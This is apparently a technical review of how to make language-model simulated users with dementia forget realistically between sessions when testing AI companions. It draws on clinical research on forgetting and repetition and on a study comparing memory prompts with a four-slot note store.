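# Reproducing memory loss across sessions in language-model user simulators

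## Companions, simulated users and what carries over between sessions

A companion is a system that talks with the same person repeatedly over days or months. Some developers build companions for people with dementia. Before real people use a companion, developers may test it on a simulated user, which is a large language model that plays a person with dementia.

Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's disease hears from her companion on Monday that her daughter will visit on Thursday at three. On Tuesday, she asks the companion what it told her the day before. In testing, the simulated user that stands in for her has the same conversation on Monday, but on Tuesday it brings up the visit unprompted and asks whether there will be time to bake before three.

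Companions differ from other chatbots mainly in that each conversation is supposed to build on earlier ones. The robot in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) talks with people in dementia care about their past. At every turn, its software retrieves a stored profile with the person's meaningful activities, emotional triggers and care preferences, and gives it to the language model, GPT-4o. CareCall, a system for public-health check-ins, also keeps a long-term memory. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) credits that memory with making the system feel familiar and leading people to disclose more about their health.

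A single conversation cannot test this. *RealCompanion* (2026), which publishes every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over months, cites another benchmark for the claim that 20 turns cannot reach the depth of disclosure of a longer relationship. A test needs several sessions, each a conversation with a beginning and an end, separated by gaps in simulated time.

### Why developers test on simulated people

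*A Storytelling Robot for People with Dementia* (Tamvakas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, gives the usual reasons for starting without real participants. People with dementia are hard to recruit and engage in studies, their capacity to give informed consent is limited, and their participation raises privacy concerns.

Testing companions with real users also takes a long time. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews deployments with older adults who had mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes dementia, and their care partners. Three successive ten-week deployments included 26 pairs and produced 9,328 interactions, and a smaller study of medication reminders followed seven pairs for twenty weeks. A developer who changes how the companion stores what users say would need another ten-week deployment to learn whether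 the change helped.

Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) lists this among simulation's main attractions, along with low cost and its use where real data are scarce or sensitive. An experimenter can run a simulated user through the same day with each version of the companion, which is impossible with a real person. The experimenter also knows the facts about the simulated user that the companion should remember. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose synthetic people for *MemAudit*, a benchmark for the memory of AI assistants, because they could fix in advance what was true of each person and control what that person disclosed, without compromising privacy or needing human labelling.

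These are good reasons for wanting a simulated user, but they do not show that it would run into the same faults in a companion as a real user would. Tamvakas proposes testing this directly by having a person with dementia and a persona with the same diagnosis, stage, age and background do the same activity with the robot, then comparing where each has difficulty. He left that comparison to future work.

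### How a test over several sessions runs

The simulation starts with a persona, a written description of a person that includes her age, history, habits and, in this case, her diagnosis. Test software instructs a language model to play that person and gives it a simulated date, say Monday 5 October. The simulated user and the companion take turns until one of them ends the conversation or it reaches a length limit. The software then moves the date forward, by one night or three weeks, and opens the next session with the same persona.

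The carry-over is whatever the simulated user receives from earlier sessions, which may be the full transcript, a summary, a few facts or nothing. After the last session, a scorer, often another language model, judges how well the companion did.

Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, ran a test roughly like this one on a companion inside a children's toy. GPT-5 wrote the description of a child, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played that child through ten sessions of about 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). They did this for five different children. Claude wrote a summary at the end of each session, and the summaries from all earlier sessions were included in the next one. GPT-5 also did the grading.

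Each session was meant to represent a sitting of one to three hours, after which the child goes away until the next day. Gupta and Hsu acknowledge that they did not simulate the passage of time, so their sessions have an order but no dates. That may matter little for a toy, but if a woman's memory of a conversation depends on whether it took place an hour ago or last week, the test also has to represent the length of the gap.

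*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places the lives of 20 synthetic people on timelines of 15 to 20 months, with an average of 54 sessions per person. Before a session that belongs to a longer project, such as planning a honeymoon, the simulated user gets a summary of the facts established in the project's earlier sessions, under a heading about what it already knows. Despite the timeline, the published prompt has no slot for how long ago each fact came up. A decision from last week is therefore presented the same way as one from last spring, unless the summary happens to mention when they were made.

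Other tests carry nothing over between sessions. *VERA-MH* (2026), which checks how chatbots handle conversations about mental health, starts a fresh copy of the language model for every simulated conversation to keep the conversations independent. Tamvakas put his dementia personas through ten rounds of a standard cognitive examination and restarted the simulation after each round, so they had no earlier sessions to remember or forget. The simulated users of Gupta and Hsu, and of In and colleagues, do have a history with the system, but they don't have dementia.

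### What a language model has to go on

A language model writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it can read, including the instructions, the persona and the conversation so far. For the next reply, it reads everything again with the latest turn added. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as functions without memory, since they retain nothing between calls and any state that should persist has to go into the new prompt. Chat software resends the text in the background, so the conversation feels continuous to the person typing.

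A model's fortieth reply in a session can draw on the same opening lines, word for word, as its second. The passing of an afternoon in the story does not make the model lose details, though it may well overlook some in a very long context.

Text disappears only when it outgrows the space available, which engineers call the window. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) points out that text is then lost according to its position, not its relevance. Some software condenses older text instead of dropping it outright. Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Momento*, a benchmark for assistants that handle bookings and orders across sessions, keep the most recent dialogue verbatim, up to 80 per cent of the window, and summarise the rest.

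A language model on its own remembers nothing between sessions, however large its context window. *CALMem* (2026) notes that even a two-million-token window provides no memory of yesterday's conversation, because a new conversation begins empty. The usual remedy is a memory store, a record kept outside the model from which software picks items to place in the context. The simplest version puts old conversations back more or less unchanged. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed people over several weeks, the software gave the chatbot each participant's past conversations as context from the second session onwards.

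Training leaves lasting knowledge in a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it continues a text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes this knowledge from what is in the context and from what a product stores elsewhere and feeds back in, and attributes much of the confusion about what chatbots remember to mixing these up. The simulated woman's English and general knowledge of Alzheimer's disease come from the weights. The weights contain nothing about her Monday, because they stay fixed while the model is in use. So if she brings up her daughter's Monday visit on Tuesday, either the companion has just mentioned it or the test software put it in her context.

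### Whose memory

The word "memory" can refer to three different things in such a test, and they should hold different contents on Tuesday morning.

| Memory | What it might hold on Tuesday morning | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The companion's | A note in its memory store that the daughter visits on Thursday at three, and that the woman heard this on Monday | The companion |
| The simulated user's | The persona, plus whatever carry-over the test software supplies | The model that plays the woman |
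| The test's own record | Monday's full transcript, the persona, and a copy of the carry-over | The scorer |

Published work on forgetting is easy to misread without this separation. Gupta and Hsu, for example, include a rule by which an item's retention falls with the days since its last use, and an item that falls too low is dropped. The rule belongs to the toy. It keeps the companion's memory store small and fast to search, and it has no bearing on what the simulated child remembers. (It also never took effect in their test, since no days went by.)

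Some designs deliberately merge two of the memories. *Momento* gives the simulated customer and the assistant a shared memory module that contains the conversation history. This is harmless when the customer is supposed to know what he booked last week. It would not work for the woman with Alzheimer's disease, because deleting the visit from the shared memory to make her forget it would also delete it for the companion, which should retain it.

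The simulated user's memory can also serve as the answer key. Each of the 50 simulated people in *MemAudit* has a hidden bank of 31 facts, covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about help. The bank guides what the simulated person says, and the scorer later checks the assistant's memory against it. In and colleagues do much the same with their "reference memories", which they give to the simulated user before the session and use as the scoring standard afterwards.

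That shortcut assumes that people know the facts of their own lives. Someone with dementia may be wrong about them, or may know them on Monday and not on Tuesday. Scoring still requires the correct time of the visit, Thursday at three, whatever the simulated woman now believes, so the record has to be kept separate from her memory. It should also change from session to session. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), another benchmark for assistants, saves its simulator's complete memory state before and after every session, so that the scorer can trace when information was added, changed or stopped being valid. That state is what the assistant ought to track, but test software could use the same method to log what the simulated user remembers from one session to the next.

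A separate record lets the scorer identify the cause of a memory error. When an assistant in *MemAudit* fails to retain a fact, a judge model checks the transcript to see whether the simulated person disclosed enough. If so, the assistant's memory is at fault. If not, the judge determines whether the assistant never approached the topic, or did but the simulated person revealed too little. A dementia test needs the same procedure, but the possible causes are different. If the companion wrongly tells the woman on Tuesday that her daughter is coming at two, it may have stored the wrong time on Monday, or the woman may have misremembered the time aloud a minute earlier and the companion agreed with her. The scorer needs the transcripts from both days to determine which happened.

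### The problem

A simulated user with dementia should start each session with less information about earlier sessions than the companion has, and much less than the scorer has. Ordinary test software gives the simulated user an accurate summary of everything so far, which doesn't fade over the weeks, whereas a real person with dementia may forget a conversation within hours. Remembering more than the person being simulated would is excess retention. Withholding all memory of earlier sessions is also unrealistic, because a real person might find the companion's voice familiar, or remember that someone is coming but not who. Instructing the model to act forgetful leaves the summary in its context, where it can still affect every reply. Balog and Zhai warn that language models tend to behave as "superusers" who know too much and answer too well, though they also maintain that a simulator need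 not be perfect to be useful. A user with too good a memory would be adequate for many purposes, but is poorly suited to testing a companion for people with dementia. Much of that companion's work is answering questions it has already answered, and a simulated user who remembers the answers has no reason to ask again.

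## What people with dementia forget, keep and repeat

Clinical researchers have studied forgetting in dementia mainly with word lists, short stories and interviews about the patient's life. They have studied repetition mainly by asking relatives about it. Most of the patients had Alzheimer's disease. Few of these studies recorded ordinary conversation, so developers have to infer from them how a simulated user with dementia would behave from one session to the next.

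### Recent events

From an early stage, Alzheimer's disease damages episodic memory, the memory of particular events such as Monday's conversation. The woman may have taken in the news of the visit and lost it overnight, or she may hardly have taken it in. The review *Accelerated forgetting?* describes an experiment by Kopelman that separated these possibilities. Kopelman brought 16 patients with Alzheimer's disease to the same level of initial learning as 16 healthy people, then tested both groups after 24 hours and after 7 days. The patients forgot at about the same rate as the healthy people, and Kopelman concluded that their main difficulty was acquiring the information.

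This test measured recognition, in which people only have to pick out what they have met before. Patients do worse when they have to recall the material themselves. *Atypical Repetition in Daily Conversation on Different Days for Detecting Alzheimer Disease* (Yamada, Shinkawa and Shimmei, 2020) cites word-list experiments in which patients lost more than healthy people of their age between immediate and delayed recall. The delay in such tests is usually under an hour. By either measure, much of the loss happens while the woman is listening or soon afterwards. A simulated user that remembers everything at the end of Monday's session and loses half of it overnight is therefore forgetting too late, since the real woman might forget the time of the visit before the session ends.

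Any new memories that do form may last a little while. The review *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer's disease* describes a study by Rauchs and colleagues in which patients recalled events from the same day or the day before relatively better than events from somewhat further back. On that evidence, the woman could remember a little of Monday's conversation on Tuesday and none of it by the following week.

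A hint from the conversation partner, called a cue, can sometimes bring back what a person cannot recall unaided. Most trials of cueing concern names. *Proper name anomia in people with Alzheimer's disease*, another review, includes a study by Bier and colleagues of 15 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The participants learned the names of photographed strangers by five methods, one of which gradually withdrew the cues, and all five methods worked. Laffan and colleagues used written and spoken cues to teach 20 people the names of famous faces, and found that those with better general cognition benefited more.

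Neither trial shows whether a hint can help someone remember yesterday's conversation. If Kopelman is right about acquisition, there will often be no stored memory to retrieve. Asking "Is somebody coming on Thursday?" might help the woman if she stored the news on Monday but can't retrieve it, but not if she never stored it.

### The distant past

Remote memory, which covers childhood and early working life, usually holds up better. *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer's disease* lists many studies in which patients recalled distant events better than those of the past few years, a pattern psychologists call Ribot's law. But Addis and colleagues found deficits in both recent and remote memory, and so did *Grey and White Matter Correlates of Recent and Remote Autobiographical Memory Retrieval*. The latter study compared 15 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 14 healthy older people on the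 Autobiographical Interview, a test that asks for specific events from several periods of life.

Some of this disagreement may come from the test used. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, a review of how people with Alzheimer's disease see themselves, points out that the Autobiographical Interview samples fewer memories from more periods of life, which tends to reduce any measured difference between old and recent memories.

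Even when old memories survive better than new ones, they may have become a different kind of memory. According to one explanation in *The days we never forget*, a study of memories of momentous events, an old experience can turn into something more like general knowledge, which no longer depends on the brain structures that Alzheimer's disease attacks first. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* describes a related pattern in early Alzheimer's, in which people remember facts about their own lives fairly well but have striking trouble remembering particular events.

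The woman might therefore know that she taught at a primary school and have a story she often tells about her first headmistress, but be unable to say what happened on her first day when the companion asks. A simulated user with a rich biography can easily answer that question in detail, so excess retention can affect memories from sixty years ago as well as those from yesterday.

What happens to these memories later in the disease is less clear, and *The Pivotal Role* limits its claim about personal facts to the early stages. The pattern also varies before dementia. *Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)* reviews 13 studies that compared recent and remote events. Seven found that people lost recent events first, three found no difference, and three found the opposite. A developer who gives every simulated user perfect memory of childhood and no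 memory of the past week is treating a common tendency as a rule.

### Other kinds of dementia

Simulating frontotemporal dementia requires a different memory profile, and the forms of the disease differ. The behavioural variant mainly affects conduct and personality. In *Grey and White Matter Correlates*, the 11 patients with this variant did worse than healthy people on recent and remote events. The variant impairs memory for new material less than Alzheimer's disease does. In *Frontal and temporal lobe contributions to emotional enhancement of memory*, patients with the variant remembered more of a story than patients with Alzheimer's disease did, but less than healthy people.

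People with semantic dementia gradually lose the meanings of words. In *Grey and White Matter Correlates*, the ten patients with semantic dementia recalled recent events as well as healthy people did, but recalled remote ones less well. A woman with the condition might well remember on Tuesday that her daughter is coming, but struggle to find the word for what she wants to bake. Researchers still dispute this difference between recent and remote memory, and *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* notes that several studies failed to confirm it.

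There is much less evidence on vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply. *Accelerated forgetting?* reviews an experiment by Carlesimo and colleagues that included eight patients with this diagnosis, too few to support a separate forgetting rate for simulated users who have it.

### Repeated questions and repeated stories

Repetition is among the most common behaviours in Alzheimer's disease. *Repetitive behaviour in Alzheimer's disease* (Cullen, Coen and colleagues, 2005) found some form of it in 87 per cent of 54 patients referred to hospital clinics. Of the 54, 68.5 per cent repeated questions and 61.1 per cent repeated statements or stories. In *Repetitive phenomena in dementia* (Hwang, 2000), carers of 141 patients on a psychiatric ward for older people reported that 79 had repeated talk or actions in a fixed pattern since their dementia began. Both samples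 came from hospitals, which probably see more troublesome cases than a companion would meet at home.

The largest source on people living at home is a website where carers choose which symptoms to track. Reeve, Molin and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration of verbal repetition in people with dementia*, analysed entries for 1,707 people. Carers tracked verbal repetition for 807 of them, more than any of the other 59 symptoms on offer. Where carers named the type of dementia, they tracked repetition for 65.2 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease and 29.7 per cent of people with other dementias.

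These percentages reflect which symptoms worried carers enough to track over time, not how common the symptoms were. This distinction matters most when comparing stages. Carers tracked repetition in 57.2 per cent of mild cases, 36.0 per cent of moderate ones and 39.9 per cent of severe ones. Reeve and colleagues acknowledge that people with advanced dementia may repeat themselves less, or that their carers may have worse problems to track.

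Healthy people repeat questions too. Ready and colleagues asked people who knew memory-clinic patients well whether the patient asked the same question over and over. According to Wellbery's (2003) summary, *Repetitive Behaviors*, the answers correctly identified 88 per cent of the patients with dementia but wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the control subjects. Repeating a question is therefore not enough to make a simulated user a convincing simulation of someone with dementia.

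#### Different causes for questions and stories

Cullen and colleagues found that repeated questions were associated with poor immediate recall of a word list, as expected if people ask again because they have forgotten the answer. Repeated questions were also associated with higher scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of general cognitive function. A plausible explanation is that a person has to be well enough to notice an upcoming event and put a question about it into words.

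Repeated stories and statements were instead associated with younger age and with difficulties in executive function, which includes planning, shifting attention and holding back a response. Reeve and colleagues suggest that people who repeat stories may have trouble changing topic or suppressing what first comes to mind. In their data, carers also tracked repeated stories more often in moderate and severe dementia than in mild dementia, while repeated questions were about equally common at every stage. Removing Monday's conversation from the carry-over may therefore lead a simulated user to ask about the visit again, but it gives her no particular reason to return to the headmistress.

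#### How often, and after how long

Reeve and colleagues report a median of five episodes of repetition a day among people whose carers tracked it, with a range from about one a fortnight to 624 a day. If five episodes were spread evenly over sixteen waking hours, roughly one in every 13 fifteen-minute conversations would include one.

Repeated questions probably aren't spread evenly over time. *Caregivers’ Experience of Caring for a Family Member with Alzheimer’s Disease* quotes carers on social media. One counted the same question eight times in half an hour, and another heard a question about the day several times in about five minutes. People tend to post about bad days, so these cases are weak evidence of the average. But they show that questions can come in bursts, so a carer who enters "five episodes" may be counting five bursts or five questions.

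Yamada and colleagues measured repetition over longer intervals. They used transcripts of 1,032 calls from a Japanese service whose staff phone older people once or twice a week to chat. The calls were with 15 people, two of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Software estimated the topics in each call and calculated how similar they were between pairs of calls.

The two women with Alzheimer's disease were easiest to distinguish from the others when the calls were about a week apart. At that interval, topic similarity separated their conversations from the others' with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Repetition within a single call scored 0.78. The number of days between calls also mattered more than the number of calls, which is a reason to give a simulated user real dates rather than only numbering her sessions.

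With only two patients, the result may reflect how much each woman usually talked as much as her disease. The transcripts also leave out what the callers said, so a topic may have returned because the caller raised it. The score measures how well the software told people apart, not how likely a person is to repeat a story from one week to the next.

#### What prompts another question

In the entries that Reeve and colleagues analysed, people most often repeated questions about the details of upcoming events or appointments and about the time or date, so the daughter's visit is a typical subject. But some people with Alzheimer's disease never ask repeatedly, which suggests that forgetting is only part of the cause. Reeve and colleagues discuss anxiety as another cause, along with difficulty working out how one event leads to the next.

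*Repetitive questioning exasperates caregivers* (2018) describes a woman who asked repeated questions because a violent film on television had made her fear for her family's safety. Giving her the facts may do little to ease that fear. In *Daily time management in dementia*, an interview study, people with dementia say they ask because they have forgotten or didn't understand, because asking is easier than checking the calendar, or because they want to be sure. Someone who repeats a question may therefore still remember the answer and want to hear it again.

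### Asking as if for the first time

Many people with dementia don't know how much they forget. Clinicians call this unawareness of one's own deficits anosognosia. *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* cites a figure of up to 81 per cent for its prevalence among people with Alzheimer's disease, with considerable variation between individuals. *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness* notes that people may acknowledge one difficulty and miss another, and that among cognitive problems they are most often unaware of their memory loss.

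*Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* describes one account of how this happens, the Cognitive Awareness Model. In this model, a person normally compares how she is doing with a stored picture of her abilities and revises the picture when the two disagree. If she soon forgets her mistakes, the revision doesn't last, and she goes on judging herself by what she knew about her memory years ago. *The Petrified Self* takes its title from this outdated picture.

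The woman can ask about Thursday as if for the first time only if she neither remembers asking before nor suspects that she might have. Someone who has forgotten the conversation but knows her memory is poor can still say, "I've probably asked you this already." A simulated user whose persona includes the diagnosis may say the same even when the woman it represents would not, because the persona contains a fact that she hasn't absorbed.

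Other people with dementia are aware of their memory loss. A participant in *Daily time management in dementia* described holding back a question they had already asked three times, to spare the other person, and then asking it anyway. People who can give interviews about their dementia are probably more aware than most, but people also make similar remarks in everyday care. In an exchange from *An Automated Approach to Examining Conversational Dynamics between People with Dementia*, a person with dementia describes their own memory to a carer as terrible.

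People with dementia can be somewhere between fully aware of their memory loss and flatly denying it. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease* describes people who admit to a poor memory but seem unconcerned and act as if nothing were wrong. The persona therefore needs a separate entry for awareness, since neither the diagnosis nor the severity of the memory loss determines it.

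### Feelings that outlast the event

Wiping the simulated user's memory between sessions, though simple, would remove too much. In *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) showed sad and happy film clips to 17 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Ten patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, and each set of clips ran for about 18 minutes, according to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, a Danish summary of the experiment by Videnscenter for Demens.

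Participants rated their feelings before the clips and at three points afterwards, and took a memory test shortly after each set. The patients remembered much less of the clips than the healthy group did. Yet their sadness stayed above its starting level for more than 30 minutes, including in patients who did not consciously remember the clips. Their happiness also outlasted their memory of the clips, though less markedly.

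If a companion upsets the woman at 2:10, she may therefore still be upset at 2:30 and unable to explain why. But a simulated user with no carry-over would greet the companion cheerfully if it opened a new session then. The experiment covers only about the first half-hour, however. It doesn't show that a bad conversation on Monday would make her wary on Tuesday, so a developer who carries the mood overnight is going beyond what the experiment shows.

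Strong feeling may also help people remember the event itself, but the findings conflict. Okada and Matsuo (2012), in *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, describe two patients who lost a close relative and remembered the loss for a long time as their disease progressed. In *Frontal and temporal lobe contributions*, people across all groups remembered more of an emotional story than of a neutral one. *Emotion Processing for Arousal and Neutral Content in Alzheimer's Disease* reports no such advantage in its patients. Klein-Koerkamp, Baciu and Hot (2012) conclude in their review, *Preserved and Impaired Emotional Memory in Alzheimer’s Disease*, that the benefit may depend on how the tester asks people to retrieve the memory.

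A death in the family is also much less ordinary than anything in these stories. The two case reports are a reason to let a simulated user remember a bereavement, but not to let her remember every conversation that made her laugh.

### Learning through practice

People with memory loss can also learn some new facts if they practise recalling them. *Memory rehabilitation* describes spaced retrieval, in which a trainer tells the person a fact and asks them to recall it after increasingly long intervals. If the person gets it wrong, the trainer corrects them at once and returns to the previous interval before lengthening it again.

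In *Algorithmic Spaced Retrieval Enhances Long-Term Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, 20 people with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease used a mobile app that scheduled spaced retrieval practice for four weeks. On recognition tests, they improved 25 to 40 percentage points more on new facts they had practised than on new facts they had not. For celebrities' names and faces, the difference was 10 to 20 points. Every participant improved, and the gains had not declined about a week after practice stopped.

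A randomised trial of tablet-based training, *Efficacy of the Ubiquitous Spaced Retrieval-based Memory Advancement and Rehabilitation Training (USMART)*, found a smaller effect. Fifty people with mild cognitive impairment received the training and usual care in random order, and 41 finished. The training moderately improved delayed recall of a word list but made no significant difference on the other two main memory tests. The trial's tests measured general memory, whereas the app study tested the facts people had practised, so the app's larger effect does not mean that it improved their memory overall.

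Most of this evidence comes from people who don't have dementia or are on the verge of it. One exception is a trial by Hawley and colleagues, which *Proper name anomia* also reviews. Twelve people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease learned names for photographed faces in nine one-hour sessions over three weeks. Those who practised by spaced retrieval retained the names better than those on a uniform schedule, and could more often name the real person.

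When a companion answers the woman's question about Thursday for the tenth time, she hears the answer without having to retrieve it, so she doesn't get this kind of practice. If the companion asked her to say the day back after one minute, then after three, then after ten, she might still remember it on Tuesday. Tests with a simulated user could never show that this works if the software erased the user's memory every night.

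### Recordings of real conversations

A developer would ideally set how often a simulated user repeats herself by counting repetitions in many recorded conversations with the same people. Several research groups have made recordings, but for other purposes.

The dataset closest to what is needed comes from Gkoumas, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A longitudinal multi-modal dataset for dementia monitoring and diagnosis*. They gave tablet computers to people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and to healthy people, for two phases of 28 sessions each. Participants alternated between writing and fifteen-minute conversations with a carer at home, prompted by photographs from past decades. The paper also compares the dataset with older ones, including the Carolinas corpus of conversations and the Pitt corpus of picture descriptions. Hara, Natalie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Conversations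 between a Practitioner and a Person with Dementia*, recorded ten people with mild dementia in Singapore reminiscing with care staff.

| Recordings | People with dementia | Recordings of each person | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | 2 | 40 and 13 calls | Open conversation by telephone |
| Gkoumas and colleagues | 12, including 2 with mild cognitive impairment | Up to 56 sessions, spoken or written | Photographs of past decades |
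| Carolinas corpus | 125 | 1 to 9 | Health and well-being |
| Pitt corpus | 196 | 1 to 5, a year apart | A picture to describe |
| Hara and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Reminiscence |

Yamada, Gkoumas, Hara and their colleagues do not report how often a person repeated a question or a story per session. Hara and colleagues give other figures that could help in simulating how a user speaks. Their clients averaged 12.3 words a turn against the staff's 8.5, and 63 per cent of the clients' utterances were plain statements. That collection has only one recording per person, so it can't show what anyone forgot from one session to the next. The Pitt recordings can't either, because people describing a picture once a year have no occasion to ask about everyday plans. The Carolinas corpus contains real conversation, but only three of its participants with dementia have all nine recordings.

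In the home recordings, only three people with dementia completed the second phase, after data-protection changes and the COVID-19 pandemic stretched the break between phases to a year or more in several cases. Transcripts exist for some of the conversations of eight participants, and researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to obtain the data. The tablet also offered new photographs from day to day, which made participants less likely to repeat an old story than in open conversation.

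That may help explain an apparent contradiction. Yamada and colleagues measured recurring topics in free talk and found that the conversations of people with Alzheimer's disease a week apart were unusually alike. Gkoumas and colleagues averaged the meaning of everything a person said about photographs that kept changing. They found that the language of people with dementia moved further from their first session than that of healthy people, with an average distance of 0.16 against 0.07 in the transcripts. A simulated user tuned to match either figure could miss the other, and neither figure measures whether a person asked the same question twice.

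Better material may come from Zaslavsky, Cohen and colleagues, who planned to record the same people twice a month for six months, partly with open questions about their daily activities. When they described the project in *PROTOCOLS FOR COLLECTING CONVERSATIONAL LANGUAGE IN PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA* (2023), they had completed only the first month with their first participants. Someone with access to the home recordings of Gkoumas and colleagues could already count repeated questions and stories by hand, within and between sessions. Until somebody publishes such a count, any repetition rate per session in a simulated user is the developer's assumption, so developers should test the companion at several rates.

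## Telling a model to forget and taking the information away

Test software can make the simulated woman forget her daughter's visit in two ways. In prompt-only forgetting, it leaves Monday's conversation in her context on Tuesday and instructs the model to act as if she has forgotten it. Or it can remove the conversation, so that the context contains nothing about the visit when the model writes her replies.

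Whether information has been taken away depends on what is in the model's context when it replies. Software can show the model Monday's full transcript, have it write a few notes, and then delete the transcript. If a fresh call to the model writes Tuesday's replies from the notes alone, it has no access to anything the notes left out. In prompt-only forgetting, the fact is still in the context of the call that writes the reply, along with an instruction to forget it.

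A memory test doesn't measure memory if the material is still in the context. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on cognitive tasks, warns that digit-span scores "are not capacity estimates" when the model can see the history. A model that repeats a list it can still read is copying it. It can make mistakes, but not on the same lists as people. On nine-digit lists, the models were right 75 per cent of the time and people 33 per cent. On three-digit lists repeated backwards, the models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent.

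### Ten memory tests

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models exceed human memory and whether instructions reduce the difference. The researchers recruited 50 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person had an hour to complete ten memory tests in random order, and 40 people finished all ten. The researchers gave nine language models the same tests as text, running each test 50 times with each prompt.

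The plain prompt only described the test. A second prompt told the model it was simulating a human participant and described the conditions people faced, such as having three minutes to read a passage. The memory prompt added that "humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes". The table gives average scores for people and for GPT-5.4, one of the two most capable models in the study.

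| Test | What the participant does | People | GPT-5.4, plain prompt | GPT-5.4, memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats a list of digits | 6.88 digits | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Reverse digit span | Repeats the list backwards | 5.90 digits | 20.00 | 19.88 |
| N-back | Compares each letter with one a few steps earlier | 86.6% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Word recognition | Says whether each word has appeared before | 34.49 words | 100.00 | 100.00 |
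| Variable mapping | Keeps track of where people live as they move | 6.79 people | 8.84 | 10.00 |
| Map | Finds routes on a memorised map | 10.98 of 15 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Crafting | Combines items by memorised recipes | 12.57 of 15 | 15.00 | 13.00 |
| Narrative questions | Answers questions about the order of events in a story | 7.96 of 10 | 9.80 | 9.90 |
| Factual questions | Answers questions about an encyclopaedia passage | 7.08 of 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
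| Narrative free recall | Retells a story in as much detail as possible | 0.604 | 0.935 | 0.777 |

In the last row, software rated how similar in meaning the retelling was to the original, with 1 for an exact match.

Wang and colleagues summarised each comparison as a humanlikeness score, which takes account of the whole spread of results as well as the average. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount that results must move to make one distribution match the other. They divided this distance by the range of possible scores and subtracted the result from one, so 1 means that the two distributions are identical. Suppose half the people repeat six digits, half repeat eight, and a model repeats seven every time. The averages agree, but every result has to move by one digit. On a twenty-digit scale, dividing that distance by the range gives 0.05, so the humanlikeness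 score is 0.95.

A model with perfect memory can still have a humanlikeness score well above zero. People do well on the crafting test, so a model that scored 15 every time still had a humanlikeness of 0.811. Claude Opus 4.6 made very few mistakes with the plain prompt, but its humanlikeness averaged 0.603 over the ten tests.

Excess retention is clearest in digit span, where all nine models repeated twenty digits without an error when given the plain prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the models as near-perfect on all ten tests, but some of the scores don't fit that description. Llama 3 8B, one of the smallest models, could repeat only about nine digits backwards, and it recognised 42 words, compared with 34 for people. Its average humanlikeness was 0.766 without being asked to imitate a person. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5 per cent on N-back, far below people.

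Telling the models to simulate a person changed little. On digit span, eight still repeated exactly twenty digits. With the memory prompt, five models stayed at twenty and another scored 19.38, but both versions of Qwen3-8B dropped to about 13, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking dropped to 4.34, worse than people. The same prompt can therefore produce a simulated user with flawless or poor memory, depending on the underlying model.

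The memory prompt made GPT-5.4 more accurate on variable mapping. The prompt also explains the procedure in more detail, which may have helped.

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 examples of human performance by putting the complete answers of five participants, mistakes included, into its prompt for digit span and for word recognition. Answers from the same test brought its results closer to people's than any of the three prompts had. Answers from the other test made almost no difference, even though both tests draw on working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. Examples of human forgetting may therefore help only in situations very similar to their source. To simulate a user with dementia who talks to a companion on Monday and again on Tuesday, a developer would need recordings of people with dementia in repeated conversations, which are scarce.

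### Four slots

Wang and colleagues built the Compactor as an alternative to prompting. It limits how much information the model can keep from the material when it answers. The model first reads what a person in the test would read. At this stage it can use only two functions, one that writes a note under a short label and one that deletes a note. The memory store has four slots, based on a common estimate that people can hold about four chunks (meaningful groups of information) in mind at once. Once the slots are full, the software rejects a new note unless it replaces an old one. When the model has finished, the software calls it again with only the notes and the question.

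Humanlikeness rose on average for each of these six models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Memory prompt | Compactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.672 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.820 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 0.602 | 0.676 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.620 | 0.753 | 0.819 |

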